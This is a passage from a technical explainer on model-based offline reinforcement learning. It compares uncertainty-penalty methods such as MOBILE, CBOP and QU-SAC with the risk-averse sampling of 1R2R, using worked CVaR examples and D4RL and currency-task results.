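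3. Subtract β times the spread of these averages from the target. Real transitions keep the ordinary target.
4. Update the critic and the actor, then return to the rollouts with the new policy.

Averaging within each network before comparing networks removes most of the randomness that each network predicts, so the penalty mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty. However, the penalty is only as informative as the critic. B looks as harmless as A until the critic has learned that a fall ends the reward.

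MOBILE beat earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and in NeoRL, a second offline benchmark. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) reports averages over 12 D4RL datasets of 79.8 for MOBILE and 67.6 for MOPO. Much of the difference comes from datasets where MOPO's scores varied widely across runs. On hopper-medium, MOPO averaged 62.8 with a standard deviation of 38.1, while MOBILE averaged 103.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, both averaged about 72.

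As with MOPO, the theoretical guarantee holds only if the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the error, here the error in the Bellman target. Akgül and colleagues measured how often the penalty was that large during ten evaluation episodes. Depending on the dataset, MOPO's penalty was large enough 1% to 14% of the time and MOBILE's 3% to 85%. The 3% was on hopper-medium-replay, where MOBILE scored 105.1, so the guarantee can't explain the scores. A likelier explanation is that the penalty only has to make bad actions look worse than good ones, which it can do even when it is far too small for the guarantee to hold.

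The same paper's algorithm, MOMBO, replaces MOBILE's sampling with a calculation of how each layer of the critic changes the mean and variance of the predicted next state. For a unit that sets negative inputs to zero, a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats that output as normally distributed too and passes it to the next layer. MOMBO's final average score was 79.5, no better than MOBILE's, but its score averaged over training was 70.5, compared with 67.7 for MOBILE, so sampling noise had mostly slowed learning. MOMBO had a clearer lead on data that came 99% from a random policy and 1% from a better one. With the same penalty coefficient, MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

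### CBOP: weighing the model against the critic

MOBILE passes every model's prediction through the same critic, so its penalty leaves out disagreement between critics. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, count both sources of error. Their algorithm, CBOP, does not add generated transitions to the training data. It uses the model to compute better targets for the recorded ones, from rollouts of several lengths:

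R_h = r_0 + γ · r_1 + … + γ^h · r_h + γ^(h+1) · Q(s_(h+1), a_(h+1)).

With h = 0, the reward and next state come from the dataset, and the critic estimates the value of everything after them. With a larger h, the target relies more on the model and less on the critic. CBOP computes each target as follows.

1. Start from the next state of a recorded transition and run one rollout of H steps in each of K models, without switching models on the way.
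2. Evaluate the state reached at each step with M critics, which gives K × M estimates of every R_h. Take their mean μ_h and variance σ_h². The variance is the average disagreement among critics plus the disagreement among models.
3. Treat the R_h as independent, normally distributed measurements of one true value, with no prior opinion about it. The posterior mean μ weights each μ_h by its precision 1/σ_h², and the posterior variance σ² is 1 divided by the sum of the precisions.
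4. Use μ − ψσ as the critic's target, where ψ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the estimates for h = 0, 1 and 2 are 60, 65 and 70, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 10. The weights are then 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the posterior has mean 65 and standard deviation 4.1. With ψ = 2, the target is about 57. The independence assumption is doubtful because all three estimates share the same models and critics. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 6.7 and the target about 52. In practice, ψ has to be large enough to compensate for the understated standard deviation.

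The weights adapt during training. On hopper-random, CBOP relied on long rollouts early in the critic's training and on shorter ones as the critic improved. On halfcheetah-medium, models that had trained for longer received more weight at long horizons.

Jeong and colleagues tested CBOP on 18 D4RL datasets and report the best score on 11 of them. Its average on the 12 datasets that most papers use is 79.3. They report a 116% improvement over MOPO, based on MOPO's original average of 36.7, but the improvement is 17% when measured against the later figure of 67.6.

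In their ablation, when the target was μ alone, with nothing subtracted, the algorithm failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of the 18 datasets, and its value estimates diverged on hopper-random. Precision weighting favours estimates with little spread, including overestimates that agree with one another.

With the lower bound, the critic's estimates on three hopper datasets were on average too low by 56, 172 and 114. These errors are large, since a hopper earning 3.5 per step has a discounted return of about 350 when γ = 0.99. CQL, a model-free method that lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data, was closer to the true returns on two of the three datasets but scored worse.

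### QU-SAC and the uncertainty Bellman equation

MOBILE and CBOP subtract a standard deviation from every target, and bootstrapping adds these deductions up. If 100 steps each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting, the deductions come to 100 with a coefficient of 1. The standard deviation of the total is only 10. (If all the errors had one common cause and moved together, 100 would be right.)

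An uncertainty Bellman equation adds up variances instead. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, start from a distribution over the environments that are plausible given the data. Each environment implies its own value for the policy, and U(s) is the variance of V(s) across them. They prove that

U(s) = γ² · u(s) + γ² · (expected value of U(s′)),

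with s′ drawn from the average of the plausible models. The discount appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The local term is

u(s) = (variance of the mean value of s′ under the average model) − (average variance of the value of s′ within a single model).

The term u is the total uncertainty about the next value minus the aleatoric part. If u is 100 at a state 20 steps ahead and zero elsewhere, then with γ = 0.99 a policy that is certain to reach that state has U = 66 at the current state, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.1.

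An earlier version of the equation subtracted too little aleatoric uncertainty and gave only an upper bound on the variance. In a small example with four equally likely models, it gives 21.3, while the true variance is 15.7. The exact result requires that the policy never revisits a state within an episode and that uncertainty about one state's transitions is independent of uncertainty about another's. Neural networks violate the independence condition because each weight affects predictions for every state.

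Q-uncertainty soft actor-critic (QU-SAC) also departs from the theory in its local term. Luis and colleagues first tried the spread of the average critic's values over the models' predicted next states, which is close to the square of MOBILE's penalty. This was typically around 0.001, too small to train on, because the critics' average can vary little across those states even when the critics disagree widely. They replaced it with the variance of the critics' estimates. Each estimate already covers the whole future, so the equation accumulates uncertainty about the future a second time. If the critics' variance were v at every state, U would be γ²v/(1 − γ²), or about 49v with γ = 0.99, and the penalty would be about seven times the critics' standard deviation.

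Offline training runs as follows.

1. Fit five dynamics models.
2. Generate 15-step rollouts within each model and store them separately. Generate another set that switches models at random.
3. Train one critic per model, on equal parts of real data and that model's own rollouts.
4. Train a further network to predict U, moving its output towards γ² · (variance of the critics) + γ² · U(s′,a′). Its data are half real and half from the rollouts that switch models.
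5. Train the actor to maximise the critics' mean minus λ√U, plus the usual bonus for randomness, with λ = 1.

The penalty enters only in the last step, so the critics themselves learn from unpenalised targets.

Soft actor-critic normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which is itself a form of pessimism. Luis and colleagues separated the effect of this step from that of the penalty. The table gives average scores over 12 D4RL datasets with and without taking the lower estimate.

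| Method | One critic per model | Lower of two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's reward penalty | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Mean of the critics, no penalty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Mean minus the critics' standard deviation | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC | 70.4 | 70.2 |

MOPO has a single group of critics, not one group per model. When each model has one critic, QU-SAC has a large advantage over the unpenalised mean, scoring 104.7 against 41.4 on hopper-medium. When each model has two critics, the version with no explicit penalty does as well as QU-SAC. Luis and colleagues suspect that λ = 1 is too cautious when combined with the rule of taking the lower of the two critics' estimates. Either way, a good score from an algorithm that uses this rule is weak evidence that its uncertainty penalty helps.

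The published scores of the three algorithms differ most where the data include good episodes.

| Average over the three robots | MOPO, later runs | MOBILE | CBOP | QU-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.7 | 31.5 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Medium | 73.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| Medium-replay | 83.4 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 74.0 |
| Medium-expert | 88.9 | 109.3 | 111.4 | 95.5 |
| All 12 datasets | 67.6 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.2 |

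The comparison is not quite fair to QU-SAC, which used the same λ on every dataset and trained for one million updates, whereas MOBILE tuned β for each dataset and trained for three million.

### VIPO: using value errors to train the model

A penalty steers the policy away from the model's mistakes but does not correct them. *VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses value estimates while the model is still training. It estimates one value directly from the recorded data and another with the help of the model, then adds a weighted term for the inconsistency between them to the model's usual prediction error.

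In the hopper example, mistaking a torso angle of 0.205 for 0.195 adds little to the prediction error, but it changes the value from 0 to 60. The extra term therefore trains the model to be accurate where accuracy affects return. The correction depends on recorded data, so it cannot directly fix predictions far from that data. A model could also reach the right value through two errors that cancel.

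### When a deviation penalty agrees with CVaR

MOBILE, CBOP and QU-SAC all score an action by a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation. For normally distributed returns this is exactly CVaR:

CVaR = μ − kσ, with k = φ(z)/α,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point with a fraction α of the distribution below it. The multiplier k is 0.80 for α = 0.5, 1.40 for α = 0.2 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. A learner that subtracts 1.75 standard deviations therefore ranks normal returns as CVaR at 0.1 would. The same holds for any set of returns that differ only in location and scale, though k then takes another value.

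The deviation score and CVaR stop agreeing when the distributions have different shapes. Suppose one policy returns 100 nine times in ten and otherwise 0, while another returns 80 nine times in ten and otherwise 180. Both have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so both score 37.5 with k = 1.75, but their CVaRs at 0.1 are 0 and 80. Like the variance penalty, the deviation score penalises the second policy for its occasional return of 180. Lopsided distributions are common in locomotion, because a few models may predict a fall where the others predict a normal step.

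The standard deviation is easier to estimate from a small ensemble than CVaR. With five models, CVaR at 0.2 is the lowest of the five values, so one badly fitted network can determine it. Jeong and colleagues also tried replacing CBOP's lower bound with a low quantile of the sampled returns, but the original CBOP did better on every task they compared and trained more stably. Because a quantile is value at risk, this result does not show how CVaR would have done.

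## Risk-averse sampling from a model ensemble (1R2R)

MOPO, MOBILE and the other penalty methods estimate uncertainty and subtract the estimate from a reward or a value. Rigter and colleagues' 1R2R, short for *One Risk to Rule Them All*, instead changes the predicted next states on which the learner trains. At each step of a rollout, it draws ten possible next states from the ensemble and stores one, favouring those to which the critic assigns low values. If the models disagree about an action, some of the ten are usually bad, so the learner trains on bad outcomes more often than the models predict. Soft actor-critic then trains on the stored transitions much as usual.

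### The averaged model

The ensemble approximates a posterior distribution over transition functions, which gives the probability of each candidate T given the dataset. Averaging the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, produces a single transition function, T̄(s′|s,a). With five equally weighted networks, sampling from T̄ means picking a network at random and then sampling from its Gaussian, as MBPO does. The spread of T̄ therefore includes both the noise that each network predicts and the disagreement between networks.

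Rigter and colleagues call the environment with this transition function a Bayesian MDP, and they seek the policy with the best dynamic risk in it. This means 1R2R applies a coherent risk measure at every step to the value of a next state drawn from T̄. They treat the reward function as known in their notation, but in practice the networks predict the reward too.

1R2R keeps the posterior fixed during an episode. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses static CVaR and lets the agent update its beliefs as it acts, like a taxi driver who finds out which roads are busy that day. That problem is much harder to solve, because the policy depends on the whole history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. 1R2R gives up both static CVaR and belief updates,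 which makes it practical for continuous tasks such as the hopper.

### Risk as a worst-case reweighting

1R2R depends on the dual form, a second way of writing a coherent risk measure. Suppose a return Z can take values z₁, …, zₙ with nonzero probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A risk measure is then a function of these n values, and the four conditions for coherence determine its shape.

Concavity and positive homogeneity together make the function the lowest of a family of weighted sums w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, because improving an outcome must not lower the score. Translation invariance makes the weights add up to 1, because a guaranteed bonus of c must raise the score by exactly c. The weights are therefore probabilities. Writing each one as the original probability times a factor ξ gives

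ρ(Z) = the minimum over permitted ξ of p₁ξ₁z₁ + … + pₙξₙzₙ.

So a coherent risk measure is an ordinary expected value under the worst permitted reweighting of the outcomes. The converse also holds, because each weighted average meets the four conditions and taking the minimum preserves them. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, call the set of permitted reweightings the risk envelope, and note that each coherent measure has exactly one. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) traces a version of the theorem for finitely many outcomes to work in statistics that predates the term "coherent".

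For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every ξ that lies between 0 and 1/α and has an average of 1. This follows from the formula with y given earlier. For any permitted ξ and any number y,

expected value of ξZ = y − (expected value of ξ · (y − Z)) ≥ y − (1/α) · (expected value of max(y − Z, 0)),

because ξ is at most 1/α where y − Z is positive and at least 0 where it is negative. No permitted reweighting can therefore take the average below CVaR. The two sides are equal when y is the α-quantile and ξ is 1/α below it and 0 above it, with whatever probability remains placed on the quantile itself.

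Each of the ten hopper returns listed earlier had a probability of 0.1, and the lowest three were 20, 40 and 70. At α = 0.2 the factor can be at most 5, so the worst reweighting gives 20 and 40 a probability of 0.5 each, and the CVaR is 30. At α = 0.25 the factor can be at most 4, so the two lowest returns get 0.4 each, the third gets the remaining 0.2, and the CVaR is 38.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, point out that the dual form connects risk aversion with distrust of the probabilities. Avoiding bad outcomes under a trusted model can require the same calculation as maximising the average outcome under a model suspected of being too optimistic. This equivalence suits offline learning, where that suspicion is justified.

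Applied at every step, the dual form turns the equation for dynamic risk into the risk-sensitive Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · (minimum over permitted ξ of the sum over s′ of T̄(s′|s,π(s)) · ξ(s′) · V(s′)).

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced this class of dynamic measures and derived the corresponding equations for finite and discounted infinite horizons. Once the minimising ξ is known, the right-hand side is an ordinary expectation under the distribution ξ · T̄. A learner that receives its next states from ξ · T̄ can therefore learn the risk-sensitive value with the ordinary update.

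The equation describes an imaginary adversary that makes bad next states more likely at every step, by a factor of up to 1/α. The adversary can only reweight outcomes that the ensemble already predicts. RAMBO, another algorithm by Rigter and colleagues, instead trains the model itself to be adversarial.

### The algorithm

1. Train seven dynamics networks on the dataset and keep the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best.

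2. Draw a state from the dataset and an action from the current policy.

3. Draw m = 10 candidate next states from T̄ and rank them by the critic's estimate of their value.

4. Compute the worst permitted reweighting of the ten candidates and sample one of them from it.

5. Store the transition and continue from the sampled state. A rollout lasts one step or five, depending on the dataset.

6. Train soft actor-critic on batches of 256 transitions, half real and half generated, and return to step 2 with the new policy.

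The next table shows step 4 for one hopper action with invented values. In the two worst candidates the hopper is about to fall.

| Rank | Value of the candidate | Ordinary sampling | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Wang, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 52 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.107 |
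| 5 | 57 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 58 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 61 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 63 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Average value | | 47.5 | 45.7 | 33.8 | 37.2 |

At α = 0.9, 1R2R drops the best candidate and samples evenly from the other nine. At α = 0.5 it samples from the worst five, so the hopper is about to fall in 40% of the stored transitions instead of 20%. If 10α is not a whole number, one of the sampled candidates gets a lower probability than the rest. At α = 0.75, the worst seven each have probability 0.133 and the eighth-worst has probability 0.067.

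Ten candidates only approximate the continuous distribution T̄, though the approximation becomes exact as the number of candidates, m, grows. When values are normally distributed, the ten-sample version lowers the average value slightly less than true CVaR does: by 0.74 standard deviations instead of 0.80 at α = 0.5, and by 0.17 instead of 0.195 at α = 0.9.

The last column of the table uses the Wang risk measure, which comes from insurance pricing. It passes the cumulative probabilities through the function g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and a larger η means more caution. The candidate with rank i gets probability g(i/10) − g((i − 1)/10). (The paper's appendix prints a different expression for the best candidate, evidently a misprint because it would give that candidate a probability of 1.) Every candidate can still be selected. Rigter and colleagues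 included this variant because CVaR ignores the best outcomes, which can needlessly reduce performance, but after their tests they recommended CVaR as the default.

For a normal distribution, the Wang measure equals the mean minus η standard deviations, and Rigter and colleagues tried η = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75. For CVaR they tried α = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which for the same distribution subtract 0.195, 0.50 and 0.80 standard deviations. The two versions therefore covered nearly the same range of risk aversion.

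1R2R adapts the method of Tamar and colleagues, who worked online without a learned model and considered only the environment's randomness. They derived a policy gradient specifically for risk, whereas Rigter and colleagues kept soft actor-critic's standard gradient, which they found worked well and needed few changes to existing code. The risk measure of Tamar and colleagues covers the randomness of the policy's own actions, but 1R2R draws the action first and reweights only what follows. It therefore does not penalise a policy for acting randomly, a difference that Rigter and colleagues do not discuss.

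### The Gaussian case

Rigter and colleagues show with a simple case that the reweighting penalises both kinds of uncertainty. Let the state be a single number. Each network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, the aleatoric part. The networks' means are themselves normally distributed around μ₀ with standard deviation σ_E, the epistemic part. A draw from T̄ is then μ₀ plus two independent normal errors, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_E². Suppose also that the value function is a straight line with slope K near μ₀. The value of the next state is then normal with standard deviation |K| · √(σ_E² + σ_A²), and the formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution gives

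CVaR = V(μ₀) − |K| · √(σ_E² + σ_A²) · φ(z_α)/α,

where φ(z_α)/α is the multiplier k from the comparison of deviation penalties with CVaR.

The paper gives no numerical example, but a simple one sets K = 1 and compares an action that the data support with one that they do not.

| | Supported action | Unsupported action |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the mean prediction | 10 | 12 |
| σ_A | 1 | 1 |
| σ_E | 0.2 | 4 |
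| Total standard deviation | 1.02 | 4.12 |
| Score at α = 0.5 | 9.19 | 8.71 |
| Score at α = 0.9 | 9.80 | 11.20 |

An ordinary learner picks the unsupported action, because 12 is more than 10. At α = 0.5, the learner picks the action that the data supports. At α = 0.9, the deduction is too small to prevent model exploitation, and the learner picks the unsupported action again. The two actions score the same at an α of about 0.6.

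Swapping σ_A and σ_E leaves every score unchanged. An action with plentiful data and very noisy results gets the same score, 8.71, as one with hardly any data and steady results. Rigter and colleagues intended this, arguing that a risk-averse policy should avoid bad outcomes whatever their source and that one mechanism for both sources is simpler than two.

### How mild settings add up

Since 1R2R applies the measure at every step, small deductions can add up. In the example, at α = 0.9, the deduction for the unsupported action is about 0.6 larger than for the supported one. If the unsupported action leads to further steps with the same uncertainty and no further predicted gain, the extra deductions exceed its advantage of 2 after four steps.

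Rigter and colleagues mention this effect to explain why their settings of α look so moderate. A rough calculation, not in their paper, gives an idea of its size. Suppose every step changes the value by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.99. At α = 0.9, each step lowers the policy's score by 0.195 before discounting, and the discounted reductions add up to 19.3. The discounted return has a standard deviation of only 7.0, because independent changes partly cancel. The score is therefore 2.75 standard deviations below the policy's mean return. To give the same score, static CVaR would have to average the worst 0.8% of episodes.

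In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) construct an extreme case with α = 0.1, in which an agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a route that usually gains 2. The route leads to a loss of 5 only if four branches, each with a probability of 10%, occur in a row, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Applied at each step, CVaR at α = 0.1 treats every one of these branches as certain, so the agent accepts the loss of 4. At α = 0.9, CVaR would raise the probability of each branch only from 10% to 11.1%, and the chance of all four to about 1.5 in 10,000. At its moderate settings, 1R2R therefore becomes cautious mainly in response to ordinary variation at every step and does little about rare disasters.

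The static version in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* prevents this growth by giving the adversary a single budget for the whole episode. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make any course of events at most ten times as likely. If it uses a factor of 5 to make a bad model more likely, it has only a factor of 2 left for bad luck within that model. 1R2R resets the budget at every step, so even at α = 0.9, a particular sequence of 100 transitions can become more than 37,000 times as likely.

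Letting the deductions accumulate is arguably right when the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose the networks disagree about the friction under the hopper's foot and one of them is right. The error is then the same at every step, so it does not cancel. Picking a new network at each step turns this one lasting error into many independent ones. Applying the risk measure at each step corrects for this, and the 19.3 in the calculation above would then be the right deduction.

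Rigter and colleagues defend dynamic risk for different reasons. They argue that it discourages the policy from leaving the region covered by the data at any step, and that it requires changing only single transitions. Static risk would probably require reweighting whole trajectories, and long trajectories from a learned model are unreliable. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) objects that model errors also compound over several steps in 1R2R, and that learning a model takes a lot of computation. Rollouts of one to five steps limit the compounding.

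The real half of each training batch reduces the accumulation, because 1R2R does not reweight recorded transitions. If an action appears equally often in the real and the generated data, the critic learns the average of its ordinary and its risk-averse value, which halves the deduction. The supported action would score 9.59 at α = 0.5 instead of 9.19. The unsupported action has no recorded transitions, so it keeps its full deduction and scores 8.71. If this reasoning carries over to neural networks, which do not separate recorded from unrecorded actions as sharply, mixing in real data makes 1R2R more averse to missing data than to noise, although its objective treats them alike.

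Rigter and colleagues do not make this argument. They acknowledge that the algorithm no longer solves the risk-sensitive Bellman equation exactly when it uses real data, but they keep the data because performance dropped without it. They think this is probably because real transitions compensate for errors in the model.

### What ensemble disagreement misses

The formula protects against model exploitation only if σ_E is large wherever the model is wrong. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge some ways this condition can fail, but the numerical examples below are not theirs.

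The most serious failure is an error that all the networks share. If their predictions for the unsupported action agreed, so that its σ_E were 0.2 instead of 4, its score at α = 0.5 would be 11.19. It would beat the supported action by 2 at every α, because both actions would get the same deduction. Greater caution cannot help, since reweighting changes only the probabilities of outcomes that the networks predict, and so cannot make a fall more likely if none of them predicts one.

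*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) isolates this problem. A car plans a route from a fixed dataset that covers a grid well except for one hazardous cell on the short route. One agent applies CVaR to a single best estimate of the crash probability. It behaves unsafely as long as the data contain too few visits to the hazard, because a crash that the estimate leaves out does not appear in the tail. Another agent applies the same CVaR objective to a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions plausible given the data. It avoids the short route before anyone has observed a crash there, and continues to avoid it once the crash probability is known. An ensemble falls between these two agents, and how close it comes to the second depends on how much its members differ.

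Rigter concedes that when an ensemble underestimates epistemic uncertainty, the agent may enter regions where the model is highly inaccurate. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection to ensembles of value functions, arguing that taking the lowest of several estimates can misrepresent uncertainty where data are scarce. It proposes explicit uncertainty sets over the values instead.

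Noise can also mask epistemic uncertainty, because the variances of the two add. With σ_A = 3, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 raises the total standard deviation only from 3 to 3.16. At α = 0.5, this increases the deduction by 0.13. In an environment without noise, the deduction for the same disagreement would be 0.80. In the noisy environment, the learner could therefore choose an unsupported action whose value the model overestimates by only 0.2. Lowering α can compensate, but it also makes the learner avoid more of the harmless noise.

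The slope K matters as well. Where the value function is flat, K is zero and the penalty disappears, however much the networks disagree. MOBILE's penalty has the same property, which helps when the disagreement is harmless but not when the critic has yet to learn what a fall costs. (The assumption of a straight line is less of a concern. The algorithm ranks the values of actual samples, so it can detect a sudden drop that the formula would miss.)

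The ranking in the published algorithm also leaves out the immediate reward and uses only the value of the next state. If the networks agree on where an action leads but disagree about its immediate reward, the ranking does not reflect the disagreement, even though 1R2R learns the reward from the same data as the transitions.

Finally, each network predicts a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Suppose the hopper's foot slips one time in ten. On a suitable scale, the next state is −3 after a slip and 0.33 otherwise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and standard deviation, but it puts the probability of a state below −2.5 at only 0.6%, when the true probability is 10%. If value increases linearly with the state, the CVaR at 0.1 on the same scale is −3 for the true distribution and −1.75 for the Gaussian. More data would not help, because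 every network would converge on the same Gaussian. Rigter and colleagues say their implementation does not suit environments with several distinct outcomes, and they propose more flexible generative models as the next step.

### Composite risk measures

As a remedy for poorly calibrated uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues suggest composite risk measures. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, define these for two sources of uncertainty. The calculation first applies one risk measure to the noise within each model, which gives one score per model. It then applies a second risk measure to the scores across models:

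composite risk = ρ_E(ρ_A(Z | model)).

Eriksson and colleagues prove that the result is coherent if both parts are, so the dual form still applies.

In the Gaussian case the two deductions simply add up. If k_A and k_E are the values of φ(z_α)/α for the two levels of α, the score is

V(μ₀) − |K| · (k_A · σ_A + k_E · σ_E).

A user who cares only about the average return can set the inner level to 1, so that k_A is zero and noise does not lower the score. With the outer level at 0.5, the supported action in the earlier example scores 9.84 and the unsupported one 8.81. The masking problem also disappears, because raising σ_E from 0 to 1 now lowers the score by 0.80 at any noise level.

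Other researchers have applied a coherent risk measure only to the distribution over models. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses the dual form to reweight a posterior distribution over model parameters, and *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reweights a distribution over transition models for each state and action. In both, the imaginary adversary chooses among models, whereas in 1R2R it chooses among next states.

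Setting the outer measure to a plain average, so that only the noise within each model counts, works poorly as a risk measure. Eriksson and colleagues compared this average with the composite measure on random mixtures of 100 normal distributions. Averaging the CVaRs of the separate distributions always understated the risk in the pooled data, most severely at α of 0.5 and below, while the composite measure came closer. 1R2R avoids this error because it applies CVaR to the pooled predictions. In a simulated highway with ten cars, the composite version of Eriksson and colleagues' algorithm also crashed less often than the averaging version. But that algorithm learns online and has no dynamics model, so the result is weak evidence of how a composite 1R2R would perform.

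A composite measure would not solve every problem described above either. If the networks share an error, σ_E is still close to zero, and multiplying it by a larger k_E changes almost nothing. With only five networks, a strict outer measure would also depend heavily on the most pessimistic one. Rigter's reservation is practical, since each source of uncertainty would need its own setting, and 1R2R already relies on trying out policies in the real environment to choose a single α.

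## Tests of risk-averse sampling

1R2R uses one mechanism against two problems, errors in the learned model and randomness in the environment. Rigter and colleagues tested it on tasks that involve these problems to different degrees. The D4RL robot tasks are deterministic, so risk aversion can help there only by discouraging model exploitation. In a currency-trading task, the data cover the possible situations well and the risk comes from randomness. Tasks with simulated HIV treatment and with robots pushed by wind have both problems.

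### How the experiments work

Every score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and over the last ten of each run's 2,000 iterations. On the 12 D4RL datasets, the score is the average return. On the noisy tasks, the main score is static CVaR at 0.1, the mean return of the worst tenth of episodes. At each evaluation, that is the worst 20 of 200 episodes for currency and HIV, but only the worst 2 of 20 for the robots in the wind, which gives a noisier estimate.

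Tail scores use the same scale as average scores, so a tail score of 50 means that returns in the worst tenth of episodes are about half the expert's average return.

Rigter and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. On the noisy tasks they tried six combinations of rollout length and risk level for 1R2R, four settings for RAMBO, two for CQL and one for TD3+BC. RAMBO trains an adversarial model but aims for the best average return, so it ignores environmental noise. TD3+BC has no model and pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. CODAC and O-RAAC are risk-averse about the distribution of returns and use a separate technique to stay close to the data.

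### Robots without noise

On D4RL, 1R2R scores slightly below the best algorithm in the comparison. The table averages the published scores over the three robots.

| Data | 1R2R, CVaR | 1R2R, Wang | RAMBO | CODAC | TD3+BC | MOPO, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 72.9 | 74.5 | 85.8 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 29.4 |
| Medium-replay | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 53.2 |
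| Medium-expert | 89.5 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 99.6 | 43.9 |
| All 12 datasets | 67.8 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 36.7 |

Differences of a few points mean little because scores can vary widely across seeds. On walker2d-medium, the CVaR version of 1R2R averaged 63.9 with a standard deviation of 31.8 across seeds, while the Wang version averaged 83.4 with a standard deviation of 4.8. O-RAAC averaged only 24.5 over the 12 datasets.

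1R2R's large lead over MOPO is mostly an artefact of comparing scores from different releases of the D4RL datasets. Rigter and colleagues copied MOPO's scores from its original paper instead of running it themselves, so the average is the same 36.7 that Yu and colleagues reported. Those scores come from the first release, while 1R2R ran on a later one. For CQL, whose original scores also came from the first release, they used scores for the later release instead.

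The copied MOPO score on walker2d-medium is 17.8, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists MOPO at 84.1 on the same task. Akgül and colleagues report later MOPO runs that average 67.6 over the 12 datasets, compared with 67.8 for 1R2R, which reduces 1R2R's published lead from 31 points to 0.2. The two methods are within one point of each other on each of the four types of data. On these tasks, reweighting the next states seems to work about as well as a well-tuned penalty on the reward.

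Newer algorithms do better than both. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PSPO, which averages about 84 on the same 12 datasets. PSPO has no uncertainty penalty, but it limits how far the policy moves from the behaviour policy.

### Currency exchange

The currency task shows the trade-off between average and worst-case results most clearly. An agent starts with 100 units of currency A and has to convert them to currency B before a deadline. At each step it observes the time, the amount of A it still holds, and the exchange rate p. Its action is a number between −1 and 1. A positive action converts that proportion of the remaining A at the current rate, and a negative one converts nothing. The reward is the amount of B received.

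The starting rate is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. It then follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a long-run average:

dp = 0.05 · (1.5 − p) dt + 0.2 dW,

where dW is random noise. The rate starts below its long-run average of 1.5, so waiting pays on average, but the noise is large compared with the pull. An agent that waits ten time units and then converts everything gets a rate of about 1.2 on average. In the worst tenth of cases, however, its rate averages only about 0.3. An agent that converts everything at once gets 1.0 on average and 0.91 in the worst tenth.

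The dataset comes from a policy that does nothing 80% of the time and otherwise converts a random proportion. An expert trained online for average return ends with 135 units of B, which defines a score of 100. The last row of the next table is calculated from the distribution of the starting rate, and the other rows are published results.

| Policy | Score, worst tenth | Score, average | Units of B, worst tenth | Units of B, average |
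|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R, CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 86 | 106 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 42 | 135 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 39 | 134 |
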